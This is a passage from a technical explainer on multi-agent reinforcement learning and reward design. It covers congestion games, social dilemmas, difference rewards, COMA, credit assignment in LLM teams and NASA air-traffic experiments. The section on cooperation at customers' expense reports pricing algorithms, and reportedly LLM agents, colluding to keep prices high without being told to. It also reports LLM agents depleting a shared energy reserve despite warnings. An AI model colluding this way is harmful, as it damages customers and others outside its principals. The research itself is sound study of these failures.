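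Linear delays can also do more damage when the number of travellers is limited. In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that when no traveller can save time by switching routes alone, the average travel time is at most 5/2 times the best possible. An example with three towns, U, V and W, reaches this bound. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take as many hours as they have travellers, while the roads back to U take no time. Four travellers each want to make a different one of the four slow trips. If all go directly, each takes an hour, for a total of 4. If each goes through the third town instead, two take 3 hours and two take 2 hours, for a total of 10. None can save time by switching to the direct road alone, because others are already using it for their detours.

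That example also has an efficient equilibrium, in which everyone goes directly. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) show in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* that, with linear delays, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 1.6 times the optimum. Much of the possible loss therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can make everyone's journey longer even when the new road takes no time to travel. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested this with 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), using a network from earlier work with human subjects.

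Each agent travels from O to D through either L or R. On the stretches from O to L and from R to D, each agent's cost is 10 times the number of agents using that stretch. On the stretches from L to D and from O to R, it is always 210. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route, and each agent's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

If a zero-cost bridge is added from L to R, an agent at L who crosses it and continues to D has a cost of at most 180 for the rest of the trip, compared with 210 on the old road. The first agent to switch has a total cost of 190 instead of 300. The bridge remains the better choice for each agent whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 use it and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. As in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone is worse off when each agent takes its own best action. The group would do slightly better with the bridge than without it if only two to four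 agents used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, for a total cost of 5,360 instead of 5,400.

Over 40 rounds, Goodyear and colleagues varied what the agents could read about earlier rounds. When agents saw a short summary of their own choices and regrets (how much better they could have done on another route), an average of 17.7 out of 18 took the bridge. With a full transcript that included payoffs and everyone's choices, only 4.7 did. The human subjects had averaged 14.8. The summaries helped each agent find its best route, which brought behaviour closer to equilibrium but generally lowered the group's payoffs on the network with the bridge.

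Reinforcement learners can avoid some of the loss for a similar reason. Michailidis and colleagues trained 200 Q-learners on a variant of Braess's network with two starting points. Adding a link raised the total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest possible total stayed at 300. Agents with equal learning rates settled at a total between 300 and 400. When agents from one starting point learned faster, they had shorter journeys than the slower learners, but the total was similar, so the total alone doesn't show how travel time is divided among the agents.

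### Agents can also fail to reach a good equilibrium

In the two-road example and Braess's network, learning leads to a bad equilibrium. Better learning will not fix that, so someone has to change the rewards or the network. But groups can also do badly even when a good equilibrium exists.

Without the bridge, Goodyear and colleagues' network has an equilibrium that is also the best outcome, with nine agents on each route. When agents received full transcripts, the quieter route had only about 15% of them, or roughly three, in a typical round. Many agents reacted to the previous round at once, so the crowd kept swinging from one route to the other, and the average over the whole experiment was almost exactly nine per route. With a split of 15 to 3, the average cost is 340 instead of 300. The argument from potential games doesn't rule out this swinging, because it assumes that agents switch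 one at a time.

Michailidis and colleagues found another such failure in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro. The model's equilibrium is optimal, so its price of anarchy is 1. They therefore tracked the price of learning as well, which is the expected cost under the agents' current policies divided by the lowest possible cost. When the agents had equal learning rates, this ratio eventually fell to 1. After a hypothetical new link was added, it stayed above 1 for some combinations of unequal learning rates. Slow convergence can also cause problems. Psarou and Gaweł (2025) note in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-driving cars that learn routes selfishly may need the equivalent of years of commuting to converge, and may destabilise traffic in the meantime.

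Agents can also converge on the worse of two equilibria, like the parcel robots that keep meeting at the gate. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) gives a traffic example with 22 drivers. In one equilibrium they all take the shorter route, and in the other they all take the longer one. Only one of these minimises total travel time, but in both, no driver gains by switching routes alone. The better outcome is already an equilibrium under the current rewards, so the drivers only need a way to switch together.

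### Social dilemmas in simulated worlds

In the games so far, an agent cooperates by picking a particular action. In a more realistic environment, it has to learn how to cooperate or defect through a long series of moves. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games of this kind.

Leibo and colleagues start from the usual definition of a social dilemma for two players. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. To apply this definition to longer games, they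 trained cooperative and aggressive policies, matched them against each other and used their average rewards as the four payoffs.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, but removing the rival gives the shooter time to collect apples alone. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values in Q-learning. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

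Agents with larger networks, which can learn more complex behaviour, were more aggressive in Gathering. They were more cooperative in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn, since hitting a moving rival in Gathering takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together in Wolfpack takes more skill than hunting alone. A more capable learner may therefore help or harm the group, depending on which behaviour its extra ability makes possible.

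Later experiments compare what the same algorithm learns from different rewards. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained independent PPO agents on nine social dilemmas, first with individual rewards and then with a common reward. These are the average returns in four of them:

| Game | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 |
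| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 |

In the game Harvest, apples grow back more readily when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once someone takes its last apple. Across three versions of the game, agents trained on individual rewards left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while agents trained on a common reward left about 18 to 24. One selfish agent was enough to ruin the open version for everyone. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, but cleaning earns no reward, and agents trained on individual rewards ended up with no apples.

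Both columns use the same algorithm and games, so the difference comes from the rewards. But a fully common reward was not always best. In Clean Up, agents that valued another agent's reward half as much as their own reached 1,780, almost double the result with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward made credit assignment easier.

### Language-model agents sharing a resource

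LLM agents usually receive instructions instead of a reward, but an instruction to look after their own interests can omit the same costs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told four copies of the same model to keep their own households supplied with electricity. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more per round than they produced. They could draw this from a shared reserve, reduce their use or fall back on the grid. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and barely refilled when nearly empty. The agents could not communicate, but their instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group.

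The experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each in ten runs of 24 rounds per condition. When the reserve could regain up to 13.75 kWh a round, all three models preserved it. When it could regain at most 10 kWh, its level averaged 13% to 36% below the level at which it refills fastest, depending on the model. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, the shortfall was 39% to 58%. The agents could have avoided this by cutting their use a little.

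Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this result to impatience rather than to a tragedy of the commons. They calculated what self-interested agents would do if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before, and those agents preserved the reserve. At 90%, they drained it, with shortfalls of 36% and 58% in the two scarce conditions. The language models therefore behaved like impatient agents, although they were instructed to maintain their service for as long as the run lasted. On this account, they did badly even by the standard of their own long-term interest. The comparison is limited because the calculation allowed only fixed policies and found only approximate equilibria.

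In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, some with a selfish aim and some with a collective one, and then to turn each strategy into code. In the public-goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and all contributions are doubled and divided equally. From their own contribution, a player gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, although the group as a whole gains the same amount in both cases.

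Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and aim of users with higher payoffs. The table shows where welfare settled, with 0% as the lowest possible total payoff and 100% as the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster) | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource (heavy harvesting stops regrowth) | 91% | 15% |

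Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. In small groups, several collective strategies sometimes ended up together by chance and could do well enough for other users to copy them. This result comes from users copying strategies, since each strategy stays fixed once the model has written it. The agents also could not communicate or identify who had defected. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a sign of what could go wrong, not as a forecast.

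Letting agents communicate may not prevent a bad result for the group either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five LLM agents managed a fishery, discussed rules and voted on laws written as short programs. In the harshest condition, the fishery could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them.

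### When self-interested learners cooperate

A self-interested agent playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat does better by cooperating if it cares enough about the future. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant cooperation earns 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). Constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation beats constant defection when γ is above 1/2 and beats alternation when γ is above 2/3.

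*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that cooperative equilibria exist in the endlessly repeated game but are notoriously hard to reach when agents simply maximise their own rewards. Two agents that both start by defecting never see what mutual cooperation would bring. The two Q-learners in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) did learn to cooperate in the repeated game, but only after so much experience that the paper compares it to many lifetimes in prison. Cooperation does not always last, and *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes temporary cooperation and oscillations between two independent Q-learners.

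Whether a learner cooperates also depends on the agents around it. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players, giving each agent four neighbours. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred to defect in every situation, while those with two or more always preferred to cooperate. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), where every agent was a Q-learner, cooperation peaked at about three or four neighbours. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) finds that, in larger groups, learners who take long-term rewards into account can escape from universal defection, and that this becomes more likely as contributions earn a higher return.

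These results fit the failures in larger groups. Tit-for-tat works because it punishes the player who defected. A driver who wants to punish the newcomers on road B can't, because moving to road A would only make the newcomers' journey faster.

Findings about one kind of agent may not apply to another. Across prisoner's dilemma studies, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 language models with people and found that every model either cooperated far more than that or not at all. A simple reinforcement learner cooperated in 42% of rounds.

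### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Whether cooperation is good also depends on whom G includes. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and each charges either £2 or £3. Twelve customers will buy at £2, but only ten at £3. If both shops charge £3, they share the customers and earn £15 each. If both charge £2, they earn £12 each. If one charges £2 while the other charges £3, the cheaper shop gets all twelve customers and earns £24, and its rival earns nothing.

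For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging a high price means cooperating. Moving from low prices to high ones is a Pareto improvement if only the shops count, since together they earn £6 more. But ten customers each pay £1 more and two go without, so customers lose at least £10. If G includes customers, the outcome is better when the shops fail to cooperate and prices stay low.

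Pricing algorithms can learn to cooperate in this harmful way. In a 2020 economics study, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a time, then gradually returning to the higher price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite later studies in which LLM agents also colluded or divided up markets without being told to.

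The conditions that help two learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, such as repeated meetings, memory and enough weight on future rewards, also help two sellers keep prices high. A designer who wants drivers to cooperate may therefore want sellers to compete, even if both groups use the same learning algorithm.

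## How can individual rewards be designed to serve the whole?

The ten drivers crowd onto road B because each learns from their own travel time, which leaves out the delay they cause to others. If the drivers were software agents, a designer could give them a different reward. Wolpert and Tumer asked more generally which rewards will lead agents to raise the system objective G, assuming the agents are good at raising whatever reward they receive.

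### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define two properties that such rewards need. One is alignment, which they call factoredness. Let z be the joint action of all the agents and gᵢ the reward of agent i. The rewards are aligned if, for any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

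gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

The drivers' travel times fail this test, because the sixth driver to join road B saves time but lowers G.

Wolpert and colleagues point out that a system can still end up with a very low G if it meets only a weaker condition, that G rises whenever every agent's reward rises at once. This can happen because agents change their actions to help themselves, without waiting for a change that helps everyone. Any set of local rewards that adds up to G meets the weaker condition, including the drivers' travel times.

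The other property is learnability, which measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action compared with everyone else's:

λᵢ = ‖∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂z₋ᵢ‖

Here z₋ᵢ is what all the other agents do. In the earlier team of 20 agents, the agents' contributions add up to G. If they all learn from G, each agent's learnability is 1/√19, or about 0.23. If each learns from its own contribution, the denominator is zero and learnability is infinite.

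The shared reward is always aligned because it is G, but its learnability falls as the group grows. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, compare it to paying employees in stock options. Options give everyone a reason to raise the share price, but they work better in a small company, where employees can see how their own work affects the price.

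### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to subtract from G the value it would have had without the agent's action:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The second term keeps the other agents' actions unchanged and replaces agent i's action with a constant cᵢ, which can stand for the agent's absence or a default action. Wolpert and Tumer called the resulting reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like had he never lived.

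The proof of alignment takes one step. Suppose agent i switches from action aᵢ to a′ᵢ while the others do what they did before. The subtracted term does not contain agent i's action, so it stays the same and cancels:

Dᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Each agent's gain from switching actions therefore equals the group's gain, so G is an exact potential for the game, as it is with a shared reward. This means the joint action with the highest G is again a Nash equilibrium.

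The subtraction also improves learnability in most large systems, because much of the other agents' contribution appears in both terms and cancels. In the 20-agent team, Dᵢ is exactly agent i's own contribution.

For the ten drivers, G is minus the total travel time. If x drivers take road B, their travel times add up to x² minutes, and with one fewer driver they would add up to (x − 1)². Each driver on B therefore adds x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1 minutes to the total and receives a reward of −(2x − 1). The 2x − 1 minutes consist of the driver's own journey of x minutes and one minute of delay for each of the x − 1 others. A driver on A delays nobody and adds only their own 10 minutes, so the reward there is −10.

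When five drivers take B, each is charged 9 and would be charged 10 on A. A driver who moved from A to B would be the sixth there and would be charged 11. Nobody wants to switch, and this is true only when five drivers take B. The total time for all drivers is 75 minutes, the lowest possible, even though each driver considers only their own reward.

Difference rewards can also give an agent no credit for a visible success. In an example from Tumer and colleagues, two agents can collect one token worth 10 and another worth 5. If agent 2 takes the larger token, its difference reward is 0, because agent 1 would have collected that token a step later. If agent 2 takes the smaller token, which agent 1 cannot reach, its difference reward is 5. If agent 2 were rewarded for the tokens it collected itself, it would learn to take the larger one, and the team would end up with 10 instead of 15.

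Tumer and colleagues then trained ten agents to collect tokens on a grid of 100 squares. Agents rewarded for the tokens they collected themselves competed for the best ones and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents given the shared reward improved slowly, while those given difference rewards came close to the optimum.

### Choosing what to subtract

Any constant keeps the rewards aligned, but some make learning easier than others. If the default for the ten drivers is to take road B, a driver on B always receives 0, and a driver on A receives 2x − 9, where x is the number of drivers on B. These rewards rank the two roads in the same way as charges of 2x − 1 for B and 10 for A.

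The choice of reward matters because some rewards are noisier than others. Suppose the other nine drivers toss coins, and one driver compares the average reward from equal numbers of trips on each road. The variance of that comparison is 2.5 times as large with the shared reward as with a difference reward that removes the driver, and five times as large as with one that counts the driver as half on A and half on B. No driver can be half on each road, but the difference reward can use this impossible action because the subtracted term is only a calculation.

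Tumer and colleagues report that this kind of average action almost always led to a higher G than removing the agent. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) likewise found a substantial advantage over the most natural way of charging agents for their externalities.

A related reward, the aristocrat utility, subtracts from G its average value over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by their probability. In theory it is the most learnable of these rewards. However, the average depends on the agent's own policy, so the reward changes as the agent learns. Calculating it can also take a lot of computation, since an agent with four possible moves at each of ten time steps has more than a million possible sequences. In the token experiment, Tumer and colleagues used a rough approximation, which did no better than removing the agent.

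### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to G. That amount is highest at six visitors, since an emptier bar is dull and a fuller one is crowded.

The agents were independent learners and used the same learning rule throughout, with one of three rewards:

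- The equal-share reward divided a night's total among the people who came, giving each e^(−x/6).
- The shared reward gave every agent G for the whole week.
- The difference reward gave each agent its night's total minus what that total would have been with one visitor fewer.

By week 2,000, typical runs had reached these results:

| Reward | Attendance | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | Spread evenly over the week | 3.25 |
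| Shared | Between the other two | 6.01 |
| Difference | Six people on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

The bar can comfortably hold only 42 people a week, so the best solution for G is to let one night be overcrowded so the others stay quiet. But that arrangement is unstable under the equal-share reward, because someone on the packed night gets almost nothing and would get 0.31 as the seventh visitor on a quiet night. Under the difference reward, the same move gives −0.03, because the newcomer makes the evening slightly worse for the other six. Staying on the packed night gives almost exactly 0, so people stay there.

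The shared reward also led to the optimum, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted towards G, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. The difference reward also required less information, because each agent needed only the attendance for its own night.

The same experiment shows how much the outcome depends on G. The difference reward teaches almost four-fifths of the agents to spend every week in a hopelessly crowded bar. That is fine if the agents represent data packets, but a designer who cared about each visitor would need a different G. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) reports the same pattern on a simulated beach with six sections that each suit six people. With 100 visitors, G is highest when 70 of them are on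 one section. Difference rewards again did better than local or shared rewards.

### When the counterfactual is wrong

The alignment proof assumes that the other agents' actions stay the same when agent i changes its own. A second experiment in Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer's *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* breaks this assumption. Each "leader" picks a night at the bar, and two "followers" have to go on the same night. The leader's difference reward removes the leader but leaves the followers where they were, which could never happen in practice.

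Suppose a leader and two followers produce a G of 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, and the formula for G gives the followers alone 9 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is then 1 for Monday and 5 for Tuesday, so it learns to choose Tuesday, even though G is higher on Monday. This happens because the leader's choice influences the followers' choices, which changes the subtracted term.

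When payoffs were chosen to make this problem as bad as possible, agents learning from their own difference rewards drove G towards its minimum. The experimenters remedied this by treating a leader and its two followers as one unit and removing all three together when calculating the reward. They also had a program look for agents whose choices were correlated and group them in threes. After it regrouped the agents in week 500, G jumped to its highest value.

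In longer tasks, an agent's action can affect many others later on, and exact alignment would require removing all of those effects. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) recommends leaving out minor effects if tracking them would add more noise than information. The resulting reward is slightly less aligned but easier to learn from.

Designers also need some way to calculate G for an event that didn't happen. This is easy if they have a formula for G and know what every agent did. Otherwise they may need a separate simulation for each agent, or a learned model of G. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer (2012) built such a model for a flight simulator. Singh, Kumar and Lau (2021), in *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL*, built one for large groups of similar agents. It predicts G from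 the number of agents taking each action in each situation, so it doesn't get bigger as agents join. They then estimate an agent's difference reward from the slope of the model. On road B, the slope of x² is 2x, which is close to the exact charge of 2x − 1.

### A learned version

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) replaces the simulation and the default action with a neural network. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a centralised critic that estimates Q(s, a), the team's expected future reward when the agents take joint action a in state s. Each agent's policy then learns from an advantage:

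Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

The sum covers every action b available to agent i and weights each action's estimated value by πᵢ(b), the probability that the agent chooses b. Suppose that, given what the agent's teammates are doing, the critic's estimate is 8 if the agent attacks and 4 if it retreats, and that the agent attacks a quarter of the time. The baseline is then 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Subtracting it gives an advantage of 3 for attacking and −1 for retreating, so training makes attacking more likely.

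This is the aristocrat utility again, but COMA avoids the problem of a reward that changes with the policy. A policy-gradient method changes the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action doesn't affect the average change. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives this as the reason the baseline doesn't bias learning. The baseline can therefore change with the policy, and its only effect is to reduce noise.

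The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and produces one value for each action the agent could take. With five actions and 20 agents, it has five outputs instead of 95 trillion, one for each combination of actions. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each unit saw only its surroundings. It performed significantly better on average than other methods with separate policies and a critic, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield.

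COMA's credit assignment depends on the accuracy of its critic, though. If the critic's training included few examples of an action in similar situations, its counterfactual estimate for that action is unreliable.

### Drones and teams of language models

Recent work still uses the original difference reward where the counterfactual is easy to calculate. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated two or four pursuit drones looking for two intruders in an area 50 metres square. G was the number of intruders in view of at least one pursuer, so a pursuer's difference reward was the number that only it could see. Following an intruder that a teammate was already tracking earned nothing, which gave the pursuers a reason to spread out.

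After 100,000 training episodes, the difference reward brought the pursuers to about 90% of the best score possible with advance knowledge of the intruders' paths. They learned faster and achieved better results than pursuers trained on the shared reward, and the gap was larger with four pursuers than with two, as the theory predicts. One weakness is that alignment covers only changes by one agent at a time. When two pursuers watch the same intruder, both receive 0 for it because either can safely leave. If both leave at once, they lose the intruder.

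Teams of LLM agents have a similar credit problem when the only reward is whether the final answer is right. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers a mathematics problem. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone, so a Thinker that adds nothing gets no credit when the Solver succeeds.

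Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main experiment. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. The new method also used extra computation for the solo answers. The evidence for it is therefore modest. The approach also requires a Solver, since without one there is no answer to compare with.

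Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing an agent to measure its contribution. If the Thinker's message disappears, the Solver reads something it would never normally see, and the comparison measures the value of having a Thinker at all rather than the value of that particular message. Their method, C3, replaces one message with others the same agent could have written and lets the rest of the team finish each time. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives.

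This works because a text conversation is easy to rewind. If the record contains everything that affects what happens next, the experimenter can return to any point and run the counterfactual. If something outside the record matters, such as a website that has since changed, the experimenter may not be able to do this.

Chen and colleagues checked the credits against a reference that used 16 runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 also scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the strongest competing method. These results suggest that running the counterfactual is well worth the extra computation when it is possible, at least in short conversations.

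As conversations get longer, a fixed computing budget leaves fewer runs for estimating each message's credit, although the noise in that credit doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, lists only one method that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and gives this growing need for computation as the method's limitation.

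### Difference rewards can leave agents stuck

When one agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G, so difference rewards have the same equilibria as the shared reward, including the bad ones. The parcel robots can still get stuck at the gate, where each gets a difference reward of 1 because no handover happens without it. A robot that went to the dock alone would get 0.

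The climbing game stays hard for the same reason. Suppose the agents have settled on a₁ and b₁, for a payoff of 7, and A's default action is a₂, which would give 6 against b₁. A's difference reward is 7 − 6 = 1 if it stays with a₁ and −30 − 6 = −36 if it tries a₀, the action it needs for the best payoff of 11. Subtracting 6 from both payoffs doesn't make a₀ more attractive, so the agents still need more optimistic exploration or some way to switch together.

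### Fair shares and honest answers

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to measure an agent's contribution. If the agents join the group one by one, an agent's Shapley value is the change in G when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. These values always add up to the group's total, but difference rewards generally don't. For example, when five drivers take each road, the difference charges for all ten drivers add up to 95 minutes, although their travel times add up to only 75.

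But a fair division of the result can be a poor reward. The drivers on road B are interchangeable, so the Shapley value divides the road's x² minutes equally and assigns each driver x minutes. This is the driver's own travel time, so the original problem returns. In the bar problem, too, the Shapley value is the equal-share reward, which did worst. It is also harder to compute, because an exact calculation may need the value of G for every subset of agents. With 20 agents, there are more than a million subsets, while difference rewards need only 20 counterfactuals.

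Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments are closer to difference rewards. In a VCG mechanism, participants report how much they value each outcome, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the loss their presence causes the others. A participant's own value minus this payment equals the group's total value minus an amount the participant cannot influence. Difference rewards have the same structure, and Tumer and colleagues note the resemblance.

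VCG payments compare the outcome with the best one the others could reach if the participant were absent, whereas difference rewards keep the others' actions fixed. Suppose an organiser assigns the ten drivers to roads and every driver values time equally. If one of the five drivers on B stayed at home, the organiser would move someone from A into the free place, and the other nine would need 65 minutes in total instead of 70. The driver therefore pays the equivalent of 5 minutes on top of a 5-minute journey, for a total cost of 10. Under difference rewards the total is only 9, because the place on B is left empty.

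The two methods also assume different things about the agents. Wolpert and Tumer point out that with software agents, "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". The designer writes the rewards, so he or she doesn't need to ask the agents what they want. Human drivers already care about their own time, and a designer can only add a toll. With five drivers on B, the right toll is worth 4 minutes of delay, but the amount in money depends on how the affected drivers value their time. Those drivers may have a reason to lie about that value, and VCG payments are designed to make honesty their best choice.

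## What did the air-traffic experiments do and find?

Difference rewards are easy to calculate for ten drivers and two roads, but for air traffic they can require a new simulation of hundreds of flights for every agent. In a series of experiments from 2007 to 2012, Kagan Tumer, who had worked on the theory with Wolpert, and Adrian Agogino of NASA's Ames Research Center looked for a way to calculate them with less computation.

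*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) describes a system with more than 40,000 commercial flights a day over the United States and 322,272 hours of delay in 2005. The airspace has 830 sectors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a capacity for each, based partly on how many controllers are available. The goal of traffic flow management is to keep the number of aircraft in each sector below that capacity without causing too much delay.

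The experiments deal with decisions that take effect 20 minutes to eight hours later. Human controllers still keep individual aircraft safely apart, whatever the learning agents decide.

### Why the agents are places

Tumer and Agogino put the agents at fixes, which are named locations on the map. A flight plan is largely a list of fixes to pass through, and each agent controls the traffic heading for its own fix. The researchers decided against making each aircraft an agent because there would be more than 40,000 agents a day, and none would get enough practice to learn well.

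A fix stays in place, so it is easier to connect its agent's actions with what happened next. Designers can also switch on only the agents around a storm or a crowded sector. *Learning Agents for Air Traffic Coordination*, a later position paper by Tumer, adds that agents like these are extra parts of the system that shape what the aircraft do, and that they don't take over a job that a pilot or controller already does.

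Assigning agents to fixes rather than aircraft also avoids a conflict of interest. An airline wants its aircraft to arrive on time, but nobody owns a fix or profits from the traffic through it, so the designer can give a fix's agent any reward.

### Three ways to hold back traffic

The 2007 agents controlled only the spacing between aircraft, known as miles in trail. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, added ground delays and rerouting. All three are standard tools for American traffic managers. In each 2008 experiment, the agents used one of them and had a few settings to choose from:

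| Action | Settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in trail | 0, 25 or 50 miles between aircraft | Slows the flow past the fix |
| Ground delay | 0, 2 or 4 hours | Holds aircraft at the airport before departure |
| Rerouting | Divert each aircraft with probability 0%, 50% or 100% | Sends traffic around the crowded sector |

Aircraft flying in single file at 450 miles an hour, 25 miles apart, pass a fix at a rate of 18 an hour. If they are 50 miles apart, the rate drops to nine. The wider spacing reduces traffic in the sectors beyond the fix but delays the aircraft queueing before it.

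These settings are coarse. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), traffic managers are to use the least restrictive method available, and spacing of 25 miles or more requires extra documentation and a justification. Real traffic managers would therefore have to justify even the mildest restriction available to the agents.

Ground delays are the hardest of the three to coordinate. If every agent orders a two-hour delay, the same congestion occurs two hours later. The delays help only if some agents hold their aircraft and others don't, so the value of an agent's choice depends heavily on what the others choose.

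### The simulator and the learning loop

The agents learned in the simulator FACET, the Future ATM Concepts Evaluation Tool (ATM stands for air traffic management), which NASA began designing in 1997. *Evolution of an Air Traffic Simulation Testbed into an Operational Tool*, by Sheth, Bilimoria and colleagues, explains that FACET projects each aircraft's path forward from traffic data and aircraft performance tables, and can account for wind and weather. In the 2000s, it could simulate a day with 60,000 flights in 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

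FACET is a more convincing test than a grid world because it is used outside the laboratory. Since 2016, American Airlines has been evaluating a FACET-based tool that finds shortcuts around bad weather and suggests them to its staff. The tool does not use Tumer and Agogino's learning agents.

One round of learning works as follows:

1. Each agent chooses an action, such as 25 miles in trail.
2. FACET simulates several hours of traffic under all these instructions and counts the aircraft in each sector at each moment.
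3. A formula turns the counts into G.
4. Each agent receives its reward and updates its estimate for the action it took.

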